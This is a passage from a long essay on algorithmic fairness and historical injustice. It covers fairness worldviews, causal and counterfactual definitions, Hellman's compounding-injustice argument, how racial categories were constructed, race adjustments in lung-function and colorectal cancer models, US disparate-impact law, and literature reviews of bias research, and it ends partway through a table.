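Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) propose one technical reply in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, which is that researchers should say which history they are assuming. They distinguish constructs from measurable features and from final decisions. They define structural bias as measurement that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them.

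They then describe two "worldviews". Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are close to the truth, so a college that treats applicants with similar scores alike also treats applicants of similar ability alike. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, so a college that gives them similar results does not discriminate. If the groups do differ in ability, similar results no longer guarantee this, and people in the better-qualified group may receive worse decisions than less qualified people in the other.

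"We're all equal" describes conduct in History 1. Friedler and colleagues allow a second interpretation, in which the groups differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the causes, such as a poor neighbourhood school, were outside people's control. This second interpretation would cover History 2 if segregation caused the difference. Since both interpretations lead to the same mathematics, a developer could adopt the assumption without deciding whether the records are wrong or the society is unjust.

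The choice can also depend on the point in an applicant's life at which the college thinks ability should count. A college that wants to reward potential at birth may treat later differences in schooling as distortions, but those differences are relevant if it wants students who are ready for the course now. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that many apparent disputes over whether to compare individuals or groups are really disagreements about assumptions like these.

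Yeom and Tschantz connected the worldviews to particular measures in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018). They say a model "amplifies" disparity if the gap between groups in its predictions is larger than the true gap. Demographic parity always prevents this, but it rules out a perfectly accurate model unless the groups are truly equal. Equalised odds prevents amplification if the records are accurate, but not in general. In History 1, the model meets equalised odds but predicts a gap of six percentage points when the true gap is zero.

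Because neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, Yeom and Tschantz also propose a compromise:

true gap = α × recorded gap, where α is between 0 and 1

An α of 0 means that none of the recorded gap reflects a real difference, as in History 1, and an α of 1 means that the true and recorded gaps are equal. In History 2 the true gap is 20 points and the recorded gap is six, so α would have to be about 3.3. The formula allows for records that exaggerate a difference, but here the records understate it because police miss 70% of offenders in both groups. The formula could easily be changed to allow larger values of α, but the right value would still have to come from outside the data.

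They also calculate how much a wrong assumption can reduce accuracy. When the true gap is d, a model that meets demographic parity can have an average accuracy across the two groups of at most 1 − d/2, which is 90% in History 2.

Practical guidance often makes the same assumptions less explicitly. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when labels are untrustworthy and warns that it misleads when base rates differ. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), the measure is widely used where no objective labels exist. But a lack of good labels is not evidence that groups are equal. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and they offer no algorithm for removing the disparity because that "would be treating the symptom rather than the cause".

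### Causal definitions of fairness

Other researchers have put causes into the definition of fairness itself. Counterfactual fairness requires a model to make the same prediction about a person as it would have made if that person had belonged to another group:

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

Here f is the model, and X(a) means the features the person would have had as a member of group a. The idea resembles some legal tests. In a 1987 case about Georgia's death penalty, the US Supreme Court held that a disparity between groups did not prove discrimination without evidence that race had played a part.

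Nobody can observe the same person in both groups and compare the results, but Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that an ordinary fairness measure can sometimes be used instead. Which measure works depends on how the bias entered the data.

| Source of the bias | Example | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership affects whether an event is recorded | Police and prosecutors pursue the same crime more often in one group | Demographic parity |
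| Group membership and the outcome both affect who is in the data | Richer people and people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| Group membership and the features both affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for the people who chose to use it | Calibration |

This is a good answer to the charge that fairness measures have no place for history, because here the history determines which measure applies. Anthis and Veitch also prove that, under certain conditions, a counterfactually fair model is the most accurate for a population without the selection effects in the second and third rows. They found no equally simple condition for recording errors.

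However, someone has to supply the causal structure. The first row depends on the assumption, true in History 1, that race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted but not whether a person commits it. If segregation has led more people in B to offend, the equivalence no longer holds.

The counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask what it would mean for him to be white. Bob might have white parents, and his grandparents might be white too. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or a different one. A version that changes only his recorded race leaves the effects of segregation in place, while one that starts several generations earlier removes many of them. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle which version is right.

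Path-specific fairness gives researchers more control. They decide which causal routes from race to a decision are unacceptable and require that race make no difference through those routes. A college might decide, for example, that race should not affect admission through its effect on schooling and test scores. This sounds like a direct way to correct for history, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that it can have a strange result:

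1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 90%.
2. The rule requires that 90% also be the average chance among the people this applicant might have been in the other group.
3. Nobody has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if each of those people has a chance of exactly 90%.
4. If an applicant might have had any test score in the other group, this covers everyone in that group.
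5. The same argument in reverse covers everyone in the applicant's own group.

The college therefore has to admit all applicants with equal probability, whatever their qualifications. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) adds that if the college also considers age, and age has no causal connection to race, it has to admit students by age alone. Few people who want to correct for unequal schooling intend this. The proof does not apply to every version of path-specific fairness, because some versions impose the condition on fewer characteristics.

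### Effects over time

Either history can change over time. Suppose that in History 1, having a record causes people to lose jobs, which raises their chance of offending the next year by 20 percentage points. Then 12 more of the 60 people with records in A would offend, as would 24 more of the 120 in B, bringing the second-year totals to 212 in A and 224 in B. Unequal recording would have created a real difference in conduct. An accurate survey that year would find this difference, and researchers who had only that survey could mistake the difference for the original reason police recorded more people in B.

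Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard evaluations miss effects like these because they consider all decisions as one batch and treat each person's outcome separately. But refusing one family member a loan may make it harder for another to repay theirs. People may also change their behaviour in response to the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Bernard Harcourt showing that this can cause a prediction-based policy to backfire.

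Models of delayed effects can represent some of this. The urn model of policing tracks how patrols produce new records, and other research examines what happens to borrowers after a bank approves them. An early version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) suggests that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

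These models need their own assumptions. A bank would have to estimate how much a loan raises the wealth of a borrower who repays, how much a borrower who defaults loses, and whether other lenders would respond. A snapshot of past repayments contains none of this, so the bank would need to follow borrowers over time or run an experiment.

### The case against equalising rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues reject parity measures as rules for designing a system. They start from the idea that an institution should treat people who have the same risk the same way. A doctor, for instance, might offer a diabetes test to everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%.

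In US survey data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. The 1.5% threshold would select 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans for testing, which violates demographic parity. As with lung cancer screening, doctors could equalise the rates only by using different thresholds, here 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients, and some Asian patients at fairly high risk would then miss the test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for nearly every set of risk distributions, the decisions that are best for each patient violate both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

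Ignoring race would also cause harm here. Asian patients are more likely to have diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. A nominal threshold of 1.5% would correspond to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

Equal selection rates would have reduced the number of Black patients in the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and equal false negative rates can do the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used synthetic data that closely mirrors those hospital records to select about 1,000 patients for extra care. When they chose the patients most likely to have high costs, 205 of those selected were Black. When they equalised false negative rates, that number fell to 113, and the programme reached slightly fewer high-cost patients. Black patients in these data were more likely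 to have high costs, so the original rule missed a smaller share of those who did. Equalising the rates therefore meant that Black patients needed a higher predicted risk to be selected. Among women aged 25 to 34, the parity rules instead admitted more Black patients.

Calibration, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider necessary, can also hide discrimination. Suppose Black and white applicants within each ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with higher default rates. A bank could ignore income and credit history and score people by ZIP code alone. These scores would be calibrated, because Black and white applicants with the same score would default at the same rate. But the bank could use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, which would be close to redlining.

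These results are a strong argument against applying a parity rule automatically, but a common risk threshold depends on history too. In History 1, the best estimate of a person's chance of being recorded would make B look twice as risky as A, and a single threshold would preserve the effect of unequal policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledged in 2018 that there is "no easy solution". They suggested predicting violent offences, where arrests seem less biased. Diabetes is an easier case because doctors can confirm it with a blood test and a positive decision usually helps the patient.

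In History 2, applying a common threshold means treating people with equal risk the same, whatever caused that risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues want to leave the response to policymakers, who could offer rehabilitation instead of detention or set different thresholds for different groups. They see fairness as "a policy objective rather than as a technical problem", which is close to the critics' view. But a judge who receives the score still has to learn from another source why the risk is high.

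### When an accurate prediction adds to an old wrong

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that there is reason to care about that cause even when the prediction is correct. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2023) emphasizes cases where past injustice has created real differences in skills, health or wealth, because better data would not remove those differences.

Hellman argues that if an action will compound a prior injustice, this "counts as a reason against doing that action", even for people who had no part in the original wrong. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* describes her example of a woman who has suffered domestic abuse and applies for life insurance. Abuse statistically increases her chance of dying, so an insurer that charges her more is predicting her risk accurately, but it is also making her pay for what somebody else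 did to her.

In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) finds an early form of the idea in a 1969 US court case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The company could have applied the system consistently and recorded every worker's years of service correctly, and still passed on the effects of earlier exclusion.

This approach can represent the version of History 2 in which segregation explains the difference in conduct. Under it, a court would have a reason not to use a high risk score to lengthen a sentence, even if the score was accurate. The principle leaves open how much weight that reason should have. In the insurance case, the company could spread a small cost across its other customers, but a court that ignored an accurate warning of violence might expose a future victim to serious harm, possibly someone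 who had suffered the same injustice as the defendant.

### Would the evidence survive in a just society?

Loi and colleagues think Hellman's principle covers too much. They return to their comparison between evenly spaced cameras and a model that uses past crime locations. If injustice has concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more police there and expose innocent residents to more stops, so both compound the injustice. Yet the camera system seems less unfair, and they argue this would be true even if the two systems had equal false positive rates.

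Their counterfactual test has four steps:

1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar society without it and consider whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes, and otherwise it fails.

Most past crime locations fail as evidence of future violence because the link between them may run from redlining to segregation, then through disinvestment, underfunded schools and unemployment to concentrated poverty and crime. A ZIP code fails as evidence of creditworthiness for a similar reason. A credible threat made during a crime would pass as evidence of future violence because it would still be informative in a just society.

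A medical example shows more clearly how this test differs from Hellman's principle. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in people with type 2 diabetes, and poor access to healthy food has made diabetes more common in a disadvantaged group. The diagnosis passes the test because the drug would work less well in a diabetic person in any society. Unstable housing also predicts poor results, because patients miss appointments or cannot store their medicine, but it fails the test. Loi and colleagues accept that denying the drug compounds an injustice in both cases. But a hospital can offer transport or storage to the patient with unstable housing, whereas it cannot make the drug work better for the patient with diabetes.

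Loi and colleagues recommend caution when evidence fails, but only for punishment. For supportive uses, they conclude that if injustice explains why a neighbourhood has more crime or diabetes, the case for using the evidence to direct street lighting or preventive care there is stronger.

The test also avoids a difficulty in Bob's case, because it changes an unjust process, such as redlining, without requiring anyone to imagine him as a different race. People still have to know what that process caused. Loi and colleagues reply that "reasonable confidence" about the alternative society is enough. Such confidence is plausible for fingerprints or camera footage but much harder to reach for a criminal record, which they think might or might not predict reoffending in a just society.

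The test also fails to detect unequal policing in History 1. The police make no false records, so a record proves that someone offended, as it would in a just society. The records therefore pass as evidence of past offences, even though police caught 60% of offenders in B and only 30% in A. Loi and colleagues avoid this problem in their own example by assuming evenly spaced cameras, and they accept that uneven placement would raise separate concerns about fairness. Institutions would have to check who is being watched as well as whether the evidence passes.

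The test is also unclear when injustice explains only part of a difference. In History 2, people in B are twice as likely to offend as people in A. Suppose segregation accounts for 100 of the 200 extra offenders in B, and age for the rest. Without segregation, 30% of B and 20% of A would offend, so group membership would still be informative, but less. Group membership might therefore pass the test as formally stated, because it would keep some of its value. But Loi and colleagues also conclude that crime data fail because their value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and group membership would fail by that standard.

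## What is lost when race is treated as a fixed attribute?

Most of the fairness measures described so far take each person's value of A, the protected attribute, as given. Before a researcher can compare approval or error rates, someone has to decide which groups exist and who belongs to each, and for race those decisions have a long political history.

Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that institutions created racial categories, sorted people into them and gave some a higher status than others. They conclude that race is not a property of a person in the way that height is, and Hanna and colleagues agree. On this view, the entry "Black" in a dataset records a choice that an official or the person concerned made from the categories available at the time.

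### How institutions made the categories

A US law of 1790 allowed only free white immigrants to become citizens, so courts had to decide who was white. Benthall and Haynes describe two cases. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man who had studied at the University of California, ruling that he was not Caucasian. A year later it turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white. Congress did not remove the racial restriction until 1952.

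The census changed its racial categories too. In 1890 it listed "mulatto" and "quadroon" separately. It dropped both in 1900, brought back "mulatto" in 1910 and 1920, and from 1930 counted anyone with known African ancestry as "Negro". The same person could therefore be recorded as "mulatto" in 1920 and "Negro" in 1930. In 1960 the census began asking people to identify their own race instead of having interviewers decide. A 1977 federal directive set out five groups for government agencies, and a 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity rather than a race and let people choose more than one race.

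Categories also differ between countries. Someone of European ancestry who moves from Latin America to the United States may find that officials there now class them as Hispanic.

Race is nonetheless real. Racial categories helped determine who could vote, who could borrow and where people could live, and civil rights agencies later needed the same categories to check whether discrimination had continued. Hanna and colleagues argue that the mistake is to treat race as the cause of a disparity when the cause is how institutions have treated people of different races.

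### One column, several measurements

The COMPAS data show how little researchers may know about a race column. ProPublica took defendants' races from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which listed people as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. One of its journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified defendants.

This does not refute ProPublica's finding. Random errors in a race column usually make a gap between groups look smaller, but if the errors depend on a person's history with the police, they could make it look larger or smaller. Some research has found that people's recorded race changes after events such as imprisonment, though other researchers attribute those changes to measurement error.

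A single race column also combines things that can differ for the same person. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of these from the sociologist Wendy Roth, and part of it appears here.

| Dimension | How researchers measure it | What it is suited to studying |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
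| Reflected race | The person's answer when asked what race others take them to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other visible features | Discrimination based on appearance |

Suppose 100 loan applicants identify as Black and 100 as white. A loan officer sees 20 of the first group as white, and approves 75% of the people he sees as white but only 50% of those he sees as Black. If the bank records applicants' self-classified race, the approval rates are 55% for Black applicants and 75% for white applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it records the race the officer saw, the gap is 25 points. Both figures are correct, but the 20-point gap understates how differently the officer treats people he sees as Black and people he sees as white. For a study of inherited wealth, self-classification might be the better choice, because a family's history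 does not depend on how one loan officer perceives an applicant.

Hanna and colleagues recommend that researchers first ask whether dividing the data by race is necessary to understand the problem. If it is, they should choose the dimension of race that fits the problem, collect more than one if possible, and report which categories they used and why. They should also study the practices that produce a disparity and start from the experiences of the people it harms. Benthall and Haynes add that every racial label should come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

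Keeping such notes would take little effort for new data, but often nobody can reconstruct them for old data. Collecting several measures of race takes more effort and gives an institution more sensitive information to protect.

Benthall and Haynes also see a dilemma that better labels cannot remove. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while a system that uses race reinforces the categories. They propose finding segregated groups without racial labels, and start from a standard measure of segregation:

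D = ½ Σ | wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B |

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the white and Black populations of district i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If 90% of white residents and 20% of Black residents live in one district and the rest live in another, D is 0.7. D would be 0 if both groups were spread in the same way and 1 if they never shared a district. In their version, an algorithm would use data on appearance, class and ancestry to find groups that live apart, and a fairness method would then use those groups in place of races.

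Hanna and colleagues reject this solution. They argue that people still treat each other according to race, so replacing it with "race-like" groups avoids the problem, and that users would probably read the new groups as races anyway. The proposal's usefulness also depends on context. Groups based on where people live might suit a study of mortgage lending, but not a study of traffic stops, where a police officer reacts to the race he sees.

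### How researchers choose their categories

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that dealt with fairness and mentioned race. All were published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

Of the 60 papers, 36 used racial categories formally. Twelve of these left the categories abstract, so a user could substitute race, sex or any other group. The other 24 used 14 different sets of categories between them. Eleven papers compared Black and white people, three compared white and non-white people, and two compared Black and non-Black people. Eight used more than two races, and two used skin tone. None used the exact categories of the US census.

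Only nine of the 24 papers with specific categories gave a reason for their choice. Some cited the available data or an algorithm that could handle only two groups. One of the 60 papers had no data on race, so it used the first yes-or-no feature in the dataset as a substitute. Only three papers explained how they had classified multiracial people. One used a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one left them out.

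Different studies can have good reasons to use different racial categories, as Abdu and colleagues acknowledge. But unexplained choices make it possible to hide a disparity. Suppose a bank approves 70% of white applicants, 90% of Asian applicants and 50% of Black applicants. If equal numbers of Asian and Black people apply, the bank approves 70% of non-white applicants, so comparing white with non-white applicants would show demographic parity.

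The sample covers only the conference's first three years, and one person did the coding. Researchers may also have had reasons they left out for lack of space. Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has since become more self-critical. Still, its contributors were more likely than most computer scientists to have thought about what race means.

### Colour-blind racism

Jamelle Watson-Daniels's *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* offers an explanation for why racial history disappears from this kind of work. It uses the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of how people can make racial inequality seem reasonable without expressing prejudice. He identified four common ways of doing this, which he called frames.

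Abstract liberalism means applying principles such as equal opportunity without considering who has been excluded in the past. Watson-Daniels finds it in the assumption that equal error rates are a reasonable form of equality. This example fits well when researchers recommend the same measure for every setting, and it resembles Green and Hu's objection to general definitions of fairness.

The minimisation of racism means accepting that racism exists but giving it little weight. Watson-Daniels sees a related tendency when papers motivated by racism describe their subject as "bias". Watson-Daniels accepts that "bias" can be the accurate word for a method that applies to many groups, so this tendency matches the definition less closely.

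Naturalisation presents inequality as just the way things are. A study may do this when it uses re-arrest to measure reoffending and treats each group's rate as a fact about its members. But a researcher can put a base rate into a formula without believing that it is natural, so its use alone is weak evidence of that belief.

Cultural racism explains inequality by a group's supposed habits or values. For example, a lender might see a lower repayment rate among Black borrowers and conclude that they care less about repaying debt. This frame fits fairness research worst because it requires an explanation of the gap, which most fairness measures don't include.

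Bonilla-Silva's frames describe how people talk about inequality, which makes them hard to apply to formulas. Measures such as equalised odds also require data on race, so researchers who use them are not colour-blind in the literal sense. Watson-Daniels describes something closer to considering race without its history.

The clearest example is the term "intersectionality", which comes from Black feminist legal scholarship. It described discrimination against Black women that courts missed when they considered race and sex separately. In fairness research, it often came to mean testing a model on every combination of groups. Researchers then asked how to handle so many small groups and stopped asking how Black women were treated.

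### Methods that do not transfer

Papers often say that the protected attribute A could be "race or gender", as if the choice made no difference. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that anyone who applies a method designed for one kind of discrimination to another should justify doing so.

One of her examples is a widely used test for stereotypes in language models. Its makers collected stereotypes from research and applied each one to every group they had listed as stereotyped. Because they had collected the stereotype that women should not work in science and engineering, they also counted "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype of Asian people is closer to the opposite.

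Race, sex and age also raise different problems for data and measurement. US neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by sex, so an address can help predict a person's race but is little help in predicting their sex. Psychologists have measured racial prejudice by asking people whether they would marry a member of another group, but a heterosexual man's willingness to marry a woman is not evidence about sexism. Age has to be divided into groups, and the cutoff varies. US employment law protects workers over 40, while one popular test of language models compares people over 60 with everyone younger.

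Wang argues that researchers should check whether the reason a method works in one case also holds in the next. She does not want a separate method for every group. Comparing wages works for many kinds of discrimination, and a general method can draw attention to neglected groups such as disabled people.

### Race in lung-function tests

Medicine is a practical test of these arguments because doctors have used race as an input to many calculations. One of the oldest involves the spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out.

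According to *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice*, Thomas Jefferson wrote around 1780 that enslaved Black people had a different lung structure. In the nineteenth century the physician Samuel Cartwright, who also classed the wish to escape slavery as a disease, used a spirometer to compare the lung capacity of enslaved Black people and free white people. Defenders of slavery used claims like these to justify it, and doctors continued to take race into account when interpreting spirometer results.

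Doctors interpret a spirometer reading by comparing it with the value they expect for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. A race-adjusted equation sets a lower expected value for Black patients. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each breathe out 3 litres, and the expected values are 4 litres for the white patient and 3.4 for the Black patient. The white patient's reading is 75% of the expected value and the Black patient's is 88%. If the doctor treats anything below 80% as abnormal, only the white patient gets a diagnosis.

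The adjustment reflects a real difference in average measurements among people without known lung disease. But if pollution, poor housing or dangerous work has reduced the lung capacity of many Black people, an equation based on their average will treat some of that harm as normal.

In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing the race-adjusted equations with race-neutral ones. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* explains that low lung function predicts death similarly in different racial groups and that the race-adjusted equations had not predicted clinical events any better.

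The new equations use a weighted average across racial groups, so they change the results for white patients too. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compared the two versions in 8,431 Black and white people. With the new equations, the share of Black people with a restrictive impairment (lungs that hold less air than expected) rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, while the share among white people fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

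These labels affect disability payments and employment as well as treatment. One national projection found that the change could raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut payments to white veterans by $0.5 billion. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. A lower score can also disqualify someone from work such as firefighting, so the same equation that gives a Black veteran compensation could keep a Black applicant from being hired.

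There is also a case for keeping race in clinical equations. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found that adding race to a model with height reduced the average error in predicting Black people's lung function by 47.4% in a large British dataset. When the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status, adding race reduced the error by only 24.8%. In a US survey, the reduction fell from 29.5% to 0.9% once the model included sitting height and waist size, but rose to 10.7% when it also included immigration status.

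Much of what race contributed therefore seems to come from body proportions and other facts a clinic could record directly. But predicting how much air a person breathes out is different from deciding whether that amount is healthy, because a model can make more accurate predictions by learning the effects of polluted air.

These equations also relied on a rough measurement of race. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* studied a clinic where patients reported their own race or a technician inferred it. The clinic's Black patients included immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as people whose families had been in the United States for generations.

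Since 2020, medical groups have removed race from at least eight clinical algorithms, including the kidney-function equation, but the lung equations are harder to replace. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, point out that a web calculator needs only an online update, while changing the lung equations requires hospitals to invest in their lung-testing laboratories. The new equations also don't help people who received too little compensation under the old ones. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that some researchers want institutions to remedy those losses.

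### When keeping race helps

Removing race can also hide the effects of unequal care. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer prediction in 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them Black.

A family history of the disease usually raises a person's risk, but a model can use only the history that someone knows and reports. In this sample, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of white participants reported one, although a slightly higher share of Black participants went on to develop the cancer. Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* similarly found that the amount of family history in the records of 522,105 patients differed by race, sex and preferred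 language.

An answer of "no known family history" is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient. A model without race has to give the answer the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues compared such a model with one that included race and allowed the effect of family history to differ between the groups:

log odds of cancer = other factors + β₁F + β₂B + β₃(F × B)

F is 1 if the person reports a family history, and B is 1 if the person is Black. The odds are the chance of getting cancer divided by the chance of not getting it. Compared with a white participant with no reported history, and other things being equal, the estimated odds were 1.80 times as high for a white participant with one, 1.38 times as high for a Black participant without one, and 1.40 times as high for a Black participant with one. A reported history therefore raised a white person's predicted risk considerably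 but barely changed a Black person's. The model without race multiplied the odds by 1.26 for anyone who reported a history.

When the model included race, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. The main benefit was that predicted risks moved closer to actual cancer rates in both groups, after having been too low for Black participants and too high for white ones. The model became only slightly better at ranking people by risk.

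Zink and colleagues tested other explanations, including differences in income, education and insurance, and the pattern remained. They do not claim that poor records explain the whole pattern, since access to screening and other conditions also affect Black patients' risk. They also warn that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased. Recording family history equally well for everyone would be a better long-term solution and would reduce the need for the adjustment.

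History supports different answers in the two cases. Including race in the lung equations lowered the standard for what counted as healthy, so the effects of past harm could pass as normal. In the cancer model, including race let the algorithm account for an input that was less reliable for some patients. A developer who knew only that medicine had misused race might remove it from both.

### Forbidding classification or opposing subordination

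Two patients who give identical answers can get different scores from the cancer model because one of them is Black. Lawyers disagree about whether that is discrimination. On an anti-classification view, discrimination means treating people differently because of race, whatever the purpose, so the model should not use race. On an anti-subordination view, discrimination means keeping a group in a lower position, so the model should be judged by its effect. On this second view, the cancer model would be acceptable if it helped Black patients get screened, and a model that ignored race would be objectionable if it left them out of screening.

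The Civil Rights Act of 1991 contained both ideas. It banned race-norming of test scores and also wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law. Under that rule, an employer can be liable for a test it applies equally to everyone if the test disproportionately excludes one group and is not necessary for the job.

Constitutional law leans towards anti-classification. As Wang explains, a government that classifies people by race must meet "strict scrutiny" by showing a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored policy, even if it wants to reverse past discrimination. To classify people by sex, it needs only an important interest and a policy substantially related to that interest. A public agency could therefore find it easier to defend separate thresholds for men and women than for Black and white people, even if the code were identical.

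Banning race as an input also leaves open which other inputs count as race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that this is a political and moral question that no statistical test can settle. Judges used to answer it, but developers now answer it whenever they keep or delete a feature such as a ZIP code.

The federal government has meanwhile moved against disparate-impact liability. In an executive order signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and told the attorney general to begin repealing the related rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its funding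 rules, which cover many police forces and courts.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 act. The funding rules depended much more on federal enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under them. A police force that buys predictive software now has less reason to check whether its effects differ by race, while a public hospital that uses race to correct for poor records may have to defend that choice in court.

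## Does fairness research in fact neglect history?

The papers that critics single out show that fairness researchers can neglect history, but not how often they do. Several teams have tried to measure this by reading large numbers of papers and sorting them into categories by fixed rules. None of these reviews counted how many papers trace a disparity to its social or historical causes. The reviewers recorded related things, such as whether a paper defines bias or names the people whom bias harms, so their results are indirect evidence for the charge of amnesia.

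### Research on language systems

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers about bias in systems that process written language. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness", then followed citations to find papers the search had missed. They coded each paper separately for the harm that motivated it and the harm its technique measured or reduced.

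The papers' motivations and techniques often did not match. Thirty papers were motivated by allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly, but only four proposed a technique to address it. Some, for example, warned about résumé screening and then measured stereotypes in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. About a third of the papers (32%) gave no apparent moral reason for studying bias and often treated it as a performance problem. Blodgett and colleagues also found that the techniques drew little on research outside the field.

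The exceptions show how outside knowledge can change research methods. Automated systems for detecting offensive posts tend to rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive than others. When Sap and colleagues, whose work is in the review, told the people labelling tweets about possible differences in dialect, they became significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive. Blodgett and colleagues explain that attitudes to dialect have a long history, in which describing non-white people's language as deficient helped to justify colonialism. Knowing about such attitudes gave researchers a reason to change how they collected labels, which they would not have found in any fairness measure.

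Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers published over ten years by the Association for Computational Linguistics and at the NeurIPS, AAAI and FAccT conferences. They recorded what kind of bias each paper studied, whether it defined bias, whether it distinguished bias from harm, and whether it advised people who build or use AI systems. By their count, 155 papers (82%) gave no working definition of bias, 79.9% studied gender bias, and 30.2% studied racial or ethnic bias. Only 10.6% gave advice on putting their findings into practice.

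Many papers in the 82% did define bias, but only mathematically. Of the 155 papers, 61 gave examples of bias and the other 94 relied on a formula or score. Ghate and colleagues, whom Ghosh and Wilson quote, measured gender bias in image searches by the difference between the numbers of men and women shown, scaled to allow comparison. If we divide the difference by the total, a search that returns eight men and two women scores 0.6. Like the fairness measures described earlier, this score does not show what caused the gap.

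Failing to define bias is also different from neglecting history. A researcher could describe how employers kept women out of a profession without defining bias. And one of the definitions that Ghosh and Wilson praise as clear, by Guan and colleagues, refers to AI favouring some people "in ways that deviate from accepted standards" but doesn't mention how those standards arose.

The sample also has gaps. A search of FAccT, the main fairness conference, returned 545 papers, but only 19 had the required words in their titles or abstracts, so the results include few papers from the conference. For NeurIPS and AAAI, Ghosh and Wilson considered only the first 250 search results each. Their counts by date also conflict. In one place, they report that 94 of the 155 papers with no definition were published in the past five years, and in another, they report 74 of 136. The review therefore cannot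 show whether researchers changed their habits after 2020.

Its figures on gender are more informative. Of the 151 papers on gender bias, 138 considered only men and women, and 114 of those mentioned this as a limitation. Researchers often explained that the available datasets had only two gender labels. They knew about the omission, as did the modellers of affirmative action who set past inequity aside.

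### Papers at two AI ethics conferences

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* covers FAccT much better. Birhane and colleagues coded 526 papers, nearly everything that FAccT and another conference, AIES, published from 2018 to 2021. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections. Two people independently coded 91% of the papers, and their codes agreed strongly.

The team's main rating measured how far a paper dealt with the unequal effects of algorithms. Forty per cent of the papers mentioned no effect on any person or group, and 31% mentioned unequal effects without much discussion. Another 17% discussed them in some depth, and 9% made them the main subject. The team judged the remaining few naive or even harmful. The table gives the share of papers that mentioned no effect.

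| Conference | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
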